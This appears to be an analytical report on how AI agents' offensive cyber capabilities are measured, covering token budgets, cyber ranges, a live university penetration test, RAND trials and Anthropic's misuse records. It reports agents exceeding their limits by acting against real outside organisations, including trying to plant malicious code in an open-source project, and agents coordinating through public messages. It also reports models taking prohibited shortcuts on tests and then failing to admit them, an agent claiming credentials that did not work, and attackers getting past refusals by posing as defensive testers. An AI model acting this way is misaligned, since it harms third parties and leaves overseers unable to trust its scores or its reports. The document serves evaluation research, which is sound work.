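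The August statement shows why test conditions matter so much. A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if the elicitation was strong.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a company set a hypothetical threshold of 20%, the model would fall below it in the first test and could exceed it in the second. A published threshold is therefore incomplete without the token budget.

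### Budgets 10 to 50 times larger

Testers limit tokens, turns or time to keep tests affordable. These limits used to have little effect on results, because older models soon lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget rarely helped. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular report that models released since about November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on some of its own.

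Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges cost up to $20 per attempt, and a few approached $100. These costs add up because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

McFadyen and colleagues describe the effect of budget with a curve. Let $s_i$ be the final score of attempt $i$, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The average score at budget $t$ over $N$ attempts is then

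$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The last factor is 1 if the agent reached its score within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. One long attempt therefore gives a result for every smaller budget, which saves a lot of money. But the curve can never fall, so it can't show whether extra tokens sometimes lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In these cyber tests, the scaffold also gave the agent feedback on whether it had completed the task. That is realistic when an attacker can see that a break-in worked, but less so when they can't tell real data from a decoy.

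McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving on AISI's 71 CTFs at 50 million tokens. They counted a model as still improving if, over the last doubling of the token budget, its success rate rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. This test is very sensitive. With five attempts at each task, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough to pass. The 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens are better evidence that large budgets matter.

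The same researchers found that newer models solved more of the CTF tasks at least twice in five attempts, and solved those tasks more consistently and with fewer tokens. The gains in number and consistency were mostly on the harder tasks. Some of a newer model's lead at a small budget may therefore come from using fewer tokens, while at a large budget its lead depends more on which tasks it can solve at all.

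Attacks can succeed more often yet cost more per success. Irregular proposes measuring this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In AISI's example, a 5% success rate with 2 million tokens per attempt means about 40 million tokens per success. A 30% rate with 50 million tokens per attempt means roughly 120 to 170 million, if failed attempts use the whole budget. An attacker who could retry freely might prefer many short attempts, unless short attempts never succeed against the target.

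McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones for the same total budget, though not on cyber tasks. On Terminal-Bench, ten attempts of up to 1 million tokens each solved 72% of tasks at least once, compared with 66% for one attempt of up to 10 million. The short attempts did better only when the total budget was at least about 5 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. A long network attack probably needs far more tokens per attempt, since an agent that restarts loses every machine it has captured.

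### Why budget and tools must vary together

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to its agents' success rate. This regularity shows why a test at a single budget can misrepresent what a tool does. If $c$ is the gain per doubling, the score at budget $b$ is

$$S(b) = S(b_0) + c\,\log_2\frac{b}{b_0}$$

Suppose a tool only saves tokens, so that every task costs $1/r$ of what it did before. An agent with the tool and a budget of $b$ then performs like an agent without it and a budget of $rb$, and the tool uplift is

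$$U = S(rb) - S(b) = c\,\log_2 r$$

In AISI's example, the score rises by 25 points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. A tool that halves the tokens needed would therefore add about 5.4 points, the same as doubling the budget. The uplift would be the same at 5 million tokens as at 20 million. It would disappear only at budgets where the curve had flattened, and many cyber tests never reach that point.

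A different tool might let the agent do something it couldn't do with any number of tokens, such as operate a program it can't replace with its own code. That tool would raise the level at which the curve flattens. Each tool might add 5 points at a single budget, but an attacker with more money could replace only the first with extra tokens.

Testers can separate the effect of tools from the effect of token budgets by adding several budgets to the factorial design. This needn't require more attempts, because a long attempt also gives the results for smaller budgets. AISI's budget experiments kept the tools the same, so they measure the effect of tokens for only one tool condition. AISI also says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. For example, an agent can hardly use 50 million tokens unless the scaffold summarises its earlier work.

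### Results on The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines, reverse engineer software and finally copy data from a protected database.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) described the range in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in March. They report that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%. This must be a relative increase, at least on The Last Ones. A rise of 59 percentage points would be about 19 of its 32 steps, but the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 16 on average with the full budget. A 59% relative increase to 16 steps would have started from about 10.

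AISI ran some models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million. For those models, part of the apparent gain from the larger token limit could come from which attempts happened to continue.

A few weeks later, a model completed the whole attack for the first time, as AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. These are the results for the strongest models, each with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

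| Model | Date of report | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |

The Decoder had earlier reported 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5. AISI's post from May doesn't explain the difference.

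The attempts were uneven, which the average does not show. The earlier Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete attacks. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6. Most of the increase in the average came from the few attempts that got past the usual obstacles and finished.

Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models that can complete the attack. The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37). The newer version's results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before.

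It is unclear whether the best models would still benefit from more than 100 million tokens. In April, AISI said that the earlier Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off at a high average, short of full completion, while Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further. They had only five attempts per model, so one extra step in a single attempt would have changed either model's label to "still improving".

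In July, AISI added two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI doesn't know whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked a specific hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. It has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks.

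These successes don't show that a model could attack a well-defended company, because the ranges have no active defenders and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access.

### Human time and token use

AISI has given two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert. Folkerts and colleagues estimated 14 hours in March 2026. AISI gave 20 hours in its April and July posts and didn't explain the change. Nobody appears to have timed an expert on the full attack.

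Human time matters because AISI uses it to predict how many tokens an agent will need. In *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026), it took the cheapest successful attempt by any agent on each of 78 of its own CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation. The number of tokens $N$ rose with human time $h$ roughly as a power law:

$$N \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

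A task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Estimating the human time for The Last Ones at 20 hours instead of 14 raises the predicted token use by only about 28% to 43%. In practice, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's round figures of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's fit the power law poorly. Even with $\alpha = 1$, a 40-hour week would take a billion tokens only if each hour took 25 million, yet a 14- or 20-hour network attack used about 30 million in total. Extrapolating from The Last Ones gives roughly 50 to 90 million tokens for a working week. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, but billions is probably too high for attacks of this kind.

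A fixed token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, so AISI's estimates depend heavily on the budget. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours, a figure unrelated to the human time for The Last Ones. The longest narrow task in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

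The budget also affects how fast progress seems to be. The Decoder reports that, for models from the past year, this task length doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower budget and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

With a token budget 20 times larger, models could do tasks about seven times longer. The power law implies that the tasks would have been 20 to 72 times longer if tokens were the only limit. This comparison is rough because the power law is based on the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the 80% figure requires reliable success. Still, it suggests that many long tasks remain too hard for a model even when it has enough tokens to attempt them.

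### CyScenarioBench and whole operations

A range like The Last Ones has a fixed chain of steps. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private benchmark, also tests how well a model chooses between possible routes. Irregular starts from real incidents and works out which decisions the attackers faced and what constrained them. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to a goal with the conditions an attacker must meet before each step. It builds a new environment around the tree so that a model can't succeed by remembering the original incident.

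Suppose the goal is a payroll database. One branch of the tree might go through a flaw in a web server, and another through a password that someone mentions in a recorded meeting. An agent that finds the web server patched has to recognise the dead end, return to an earlier point and look for the other branch. A test with only one route can't distinguish an agent that adapts from one that only executes each step well.

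The benchmark has three levels. Task-level tests cover a single ability, such as writing code. Path-level tests follow one branch of the tree and require planning over many steps. Campaign-level tests simulate the whole attack, with several possible routes and incomplete information. Irregular reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own mistakes. The drop in a model's score from one level to the next shows how much it loses by having to combine its skills.

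The environments are in some ways more lifelike than AISI's published ranges. They contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. These features test abilities that Metasploit or Ghidra would do little to improve.

Irregular's description gives no scores and doesn't specify the agents' tools or budgets. The company acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real networks and that its measures of accumulated error are still coarse. Keeping the scenarios private protects them from ending up in training data, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking them. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company has since proposed a scoring system for complete operations that extends its earlier system for single tasks.

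### Internet access changes the tool condition

AISI gave agents internet access on its ranges so that they could download the tools they needed, as real attackers do. This is reasonable for estimating misuse, but it means the set of tools is no longer fixed. If a tester removes Metasploit from the machine, the agent can install it again. If one model scores higher than another, it may have hacked better or found a better program. The tools available online also change, so a model tested in July may find an exploit that nobody had published when AISI tested another model in April.

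Agents may also come across a solution to the task, or something another agent left behind. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models made 122 attempts on two ranges. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Their attempts were not independent, so the usual margins of error would be too narrow.

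In 10 of the 122 attempts, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

The set-up contributed to this behaviour. In some attempts, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. Faulty tasks also distort measurement, because they produce failures that have nothing to do with the model's skill.

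AISI now plans to restrict internet access on its ranges more precisely, monitor attempts while they run, and require a justification before granting access. On 1 October, it posted an update on the changes it had already made. A closed copy of a software library would solve much of the measurement problem, because agents could still choose and install tools but every model would have the same selection. Testers who need the open internet could record what each agent downloads and report it with the score.

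### Prohibited shortcuts

A model can also obtain the flag without showing the skill the task is meant to test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the agent takes it to reach the goal by an unintended route. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI doesn't claim that they intended to deceive.

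The share of attempts in which a model tried a shortcut ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder. More capable models didn't consistently try shortcuts more often. These rates don't show how much the shortcuts raised scores. They are also minimum figures, because AISI searched the records with another language model, which may have missed some cases.

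AISI checks the transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no published score includes a success from a shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent captures the flag in 60 of 100 attempts and reviewers find that 8 of those successes broke the rules. The score could then be:

| Treatment of the 8 successes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% |
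| Leave those attempts out | 57% (52 of 92) |
| Count them as failures | 52% |

The lowest figure is the safest statement of what the agent demonstrated. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Testers could rerun those attempts with the shortcut blocked. Pu and colleagues applied the strict rule to the kernel crashes that agents had forced with the debugger.

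In a misuse assessment, a shortcut may indicate dangerous skill. An agent that breaks into the testing system has carried out an attack, even though it hasn't solved the task. Testers should report this separately, because adding it to the score would overstate the model's tested skill.

Reviewers can't rely on asking the model whether it took a shortcut. When AISI asked, models didn't consistently admit to shortcuts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either, so reviewers have to examine the agent's actions. This takes longer as token budgets grow, because an attempt that uses 50 million tokens produces far more text than one that uses 2.5 million. A longer attempt also gives the agent more opportunities to leave the intended route. Late successes, which make large budgets look valuable, therefore most need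 careful review.

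## Live networks, comparisons with people, and recorded misuse

Almost all the tests described so far used targets built to be attacked. On a real network, most machines have nothing worth finding, there may be no way in, and nobody has written down the right answer. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and professionals on a real network at a large research university.

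### ARTEMIS on a university network

The network has about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, and most of the machines run Unix-like systems. Ten security professionals each received $2,000 to spend about ten hours looking for weaknesses. The professionals and the agents worked from the same kind of Kali Linux machine, with the permissions of an ordinary student.

The researchers tested six existing agents and their own new one, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor keeps notes and a task list and can start any number of sub-agents, each with instructions written for its job. Another component tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarises its progress, clears its context and starts a new session, so ARTEMIS can work much longer than most agents. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between five models as supervisor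 and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

Lin and colleagues gave each valid finding points for its severity and its technical difficulty:

$$S = \sum_i (W_i + C_i)$$

The severity weight $W$ is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. The difficulty score $C$ combines ratings from 1 to 10 for how hard the flaw is to find ($D$) and to exploit ($E$). $C$ is $D + E$ if the tester exploited the flaw, and $D - 0.2E$ if the tester only confirmed its presence. For example, one server still accepted its factory-set administrator password, which the researchers rated as a critical flaw with $D = E = 3$. The flaw was worth 14 points to a tester who logged in and 10.4 to one who only confirmed it.

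| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Person 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| Persons 5 and 3 | 7 each | 100% | 68.4 and 65.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Persons 8, 9 and 10 | 4 to 6 | 83% to 100% | 53.0, 48.0 and 39.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
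| Persons 6 and 7 | 4 and 3 | 75% and 100% | 26.4 and 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | – | 0 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, outscoring nine of the ten professionals, but it led Person 2 by only 5.2 points, less than the weight of one critical flaw. That lead also depends on a debatable rule that a flaw earns its full severity weight even if the tester never exploited it. The ratings in the paper's appendix fit the published scores only if this version left at least two of its nine valid findings unexploited, while Person 2 exploited all eight of theirs. If unexploited flaws had earned nothing, Person 2 would have finished ahead. The rule also helped some of the professionals, such as Person 4, who apparently exploited no more than three flaws and still came fourth.

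Each agent ran only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small for meaningful significance tests. The study is good evidence that an agent could compete with professionals on this network in 2025, but the exact ranking is much less certain.

### GPT-5 in five scaffolds

Five of the agents used GPT-5 and ran from the same kind of machine against the same network. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4, while MAPTA and Incalmo found nothing. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference of about one task. The researchers attributed this difference to chance and hadn't expected a large gain on short puzzles, since ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation but no security knowledge.

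ARTEMIS may have outscored Codex and CyAgent on the live network largely because it ran longer. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for the full ten hours. Codex's 38.6 points are quite impressive for such a short run. Restarting the other two agents until they had also run for ten hours would have made the comparison fairer.

Incalmo's zero result is the most direct evidence on whether laboratory results carry over to real networks, because the toolkit had raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on simulated networks by 85 percentage points. On the university network it stalled while still scanning, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid sequence of tasks. The simulated networks were far smaller and closely matched those tasks. The run shows that a very large gain from tools can disappear when the target changes, though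 a single run with a different model doesn't prove that the toolkit is useless on real networks.

The other two scores of zero don't measure skill, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without refusals, so the scaffold's instructions determined whether the model took part.

ARTEMIS may also have had an advantage that the existing agents lacked. In an appendix, the researchers describe comparing its work with Person 2's and then designing a second version of the scaffold. The paper doesn't make clear whether this revised version is the one that placed second. If it is, its design drew on a professional's approach to the same network the researchers tested it on.

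### Browsers, false reports and cost

People and agents had the same machine, but only the people could use its graphical desktop. Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could take over certain Windows computers through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen on a web page and passes on mouse and keyboard input. The agent ARTEMIS found the web page but couldn't operate it properly. It looked up known problems with the software, reported two minor configuration faults and moved on.

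In another case, modern browsers would not load an old server-management page because of its encryption, so the professionals gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line and got in.

Lack of a browser also contributed to false reports. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login because the server returned an "OK" status code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login page immediately. The researchers rejected 7 of the 22 submissions from ARTEMIS's two versions, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71, even though ARTEMIS was supposed to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

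Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws it had missed if it was given hints. They gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail and up to two hours per trial. It succeeded in 8 of the 20 trials and found each flaw at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising promising targets than carrying out attacks. This is plausible, but the results are erratic. ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot flaw when told only which machine to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hint.

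The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. The $18 version came seventh, and barely half its findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, that is about $66 per valid finding, compared with roughly $87 for the professionals at $60 an hour. Neither agent figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times or of the time spent rejecting false reports.

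The test ran on a real university network, but the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Like those from AISI's cyber ranges, the results therefore don't show how often an agent would get caught.

### RAND's trial with people

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a randomised trial for AISI to study a different kind of uplift, the improvement in a person's results from access to a model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI models and the other half did not. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They attempted three chains of tasks, each forming a complete attack.

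The uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant. There was a floor effect on the harder chains, which nearly everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

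The result was not statistically significant, but a trial this small could miss a useful effect. Suppose novices made up half the sample and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38% (invented figures that match the reported gain). The margin of error on that 18-point gain would be about ±20 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from no change to a near tripling of the completion rate. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain.

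Aguirre and colleagues suspect that AI narrows differences in skill, since novices appeared to gain more and gained most on the first questions of each chain. A larger but less careful comparison suggests the opposite. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box analysed its own competition and didn't randomly assign teams to use agents, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

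Refusals also held the participants back. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups.

### The same challenges with agents

RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process stopped responding. The researchers conclude that, by April 2026, anyone who could install Claude Code had access to attacks that novices and fairly technical people could not complete a few months earlier.

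Nearly everything changed between the two studies except the challenges:

| | Trial with people | Test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Autonomy | A person decided what to do with a chatbot's advice | The agent planned and acted, with minimal supervision |
| Tool access | The person ran the tools and reported results to the model | The agent ran commands and read the output itself |
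| Participants | 157 people at different skill levels | RAND's researchers, who wrote simple prompts |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |

To separate the effect of newer models from that of autonomy, the researchers would also have had to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots. GPT-5 was one of the chatbots in the trial, where AI access made no significant difference, but it outscored five of ten professionals as part of ARTEMIS, where it could run its own commands. The tasks and the people were too different for a firm comparison, but autonomy probably explains some of the change.

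Even those extra runs wouldn't isolate the effect of security tools, because an agent can also run programs, read their complete output and retry without waiting for a person to copy text. Any of these abilities could help on a machine with no specialised tools.

The claim about novices also goes slightly beyond the experiment, because no novices took part in the second study. Simple prompts are good evidence that the agent needs little expert guidance, but a novice still has to install it, notice when it is stuck and get it to cooperate. Claude Code refused to attack the university network in the ARTEMIS study, so it won't necessarily help attack a real organisation even if it will solve puzzles.

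One of RAND's agents also built on progress that a different model had left behind on a target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems whose owners have only partly repaired the damage from an earlier break-in. The reused progress also means at least one result took less time and money than it would have on a fresh target.

### GTG-1002 and ordinary tools

In recorded misuse, the targets are organisations that hadn't agreed to a test. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and that Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

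The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, including network scanners, database attack frameworks, password crackers and programs for analysing compiled code. Its own development work focused on connecting them. MCP servers let Claude run commands and control a browser, while other software tracked the state of each attack, moved it from one stage to the next and combined the results. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) add in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Claude Code ran on a Kali Linux machine, a set-up much like that of many research agents.

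The human operators chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure the division of labour, but a short human decision, such as the choice of target, may matter more than hours of scanning.

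Claude also claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. False reports therefore occurred in actual misuse as well as in the university study of ARTEMIS. Reproducing each finding before acting on it is extra work for both attackers and researchers.

Anthropic concludes that cyber capability increasingly comes from orchestrating widely available resources and less from technical innovation. The campaign fits this description, but it doesn't show how much the orchestration added, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a well-funded group would have breached with the same tools and human operators, or with Claude in a plain shell. The tools were mostly ordinary, but they may still have been important. Taking them away might have stopped the campaign, or Claude might have written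 replacements, as agents did in the Linux kernel experiment.

Similar set-ups have since become common among the cases that Anthropic investigates. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations between December 2025 and August 2026 by actors ranging from state services to individuals, and notes that public agent frameworks now reproduce much of the same scaffolding. In one case, a group connected Claude to a decompiler through a tool server to look for flaws in network devices. The agents made thousands of decompile calls, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. This confirms that people misuse agents equipped with decompilers but, as with the kernel agents' debugger, heavy use doesn't show how much the decompiler contributed.

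### A year of banned accounts

Individual campaigns make the news because they are unusual, so a larger set of cases gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

Most of this activity was preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. The whole-network benchmarks therefore test something few of these users attempted, though those few were among the most worrying.

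The researchers also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help and the interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, and the researchers found no significant difference in risk between people who used only chat, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools. This is weak evidence about whether tool access matters, because people chose their own interface, and those with simple goals may have used Claude Code just because it was convenient. The groups that didn't use it must also have been small, which makes differences hard to detect. The result is still odd, because the score gives more points to agentic and programmatic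 interfaces. If the totals are about equal, either those points make little difference or the chat users scored higher on something else.

Technique counts were also a poor guide to risk. The least-skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002 used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts, yet received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute that score to its scaffolding and expect scaffolding to become the main difference between dangerous and ordinary users. They may be right, but their evidence comes largely from one campaign. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count how many other users had built something similar.

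### Who appears in the records

The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 832, but the sample isn't random. An account appears in it only if the person used Claude, Anthropic detected the misuse, and the records contained enough detail to classify it, so a change at any of these stages can look like a change in behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk people misuse a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company detects and documents 20% of both groups. It then improves its detection of serious misuse and catches 50% of the higher-risk group:

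| | Low-risk | Higher-risk | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misusing the model, each half | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Accounts recorded, first half | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Accounts recorded, second half | 200 | 250 | 56% |

The recorded share rises exactly as it did in the study, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also cite an increase in requests for help inside networks the user had already entered, but those requests are subject to the same selection, so the increase doesn't show how much of the rise is real.

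Anthropic's records also leave out people who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computer. People careful enough to avoid detection are missing too, and they may be more skilled than those in the sample.

Finally, the records contain no comparison group. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, but the company sees only the attacks with AI. It can observe that an attacker worked quickly, but it has to estimate how long the same person would have taken without AI. The contribution of the tools is even harder to determine, since nobody assigned one group of attackers to a plain shell and another to a full set of tools. Comparing the users who chose each would have the same problem as the kernel agents' debugger logs.

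### What misuse records add to benchmarks

The GTG-1002 campaign showed that an agent with ordinary tools and some human direction could get into real organisations whose staff hadn't been told to let it through. A single confirmed intrusion of this kind rules out the claim that such agents work only on artificial targets, which no benchmark can do. The campaign doesn't provide a success rate for a typical attacker.

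The records also show which tools and tasks people choose when no researcher sets them. GTG-1002's operators made the decisions about targets and stolen data themselves and delegated most of the work in between to Claude. They got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security companies doing defensive tests. A benchmark would not capture this division of work if it allowed no human intervention, or the deception if it turned off the model's safeguards.

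Testers who cap an agent's budget at what an attacker could reasonably afford may set the cap too low, because attackers can use stolen access. In one of the 2026 cases, a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for the computing.
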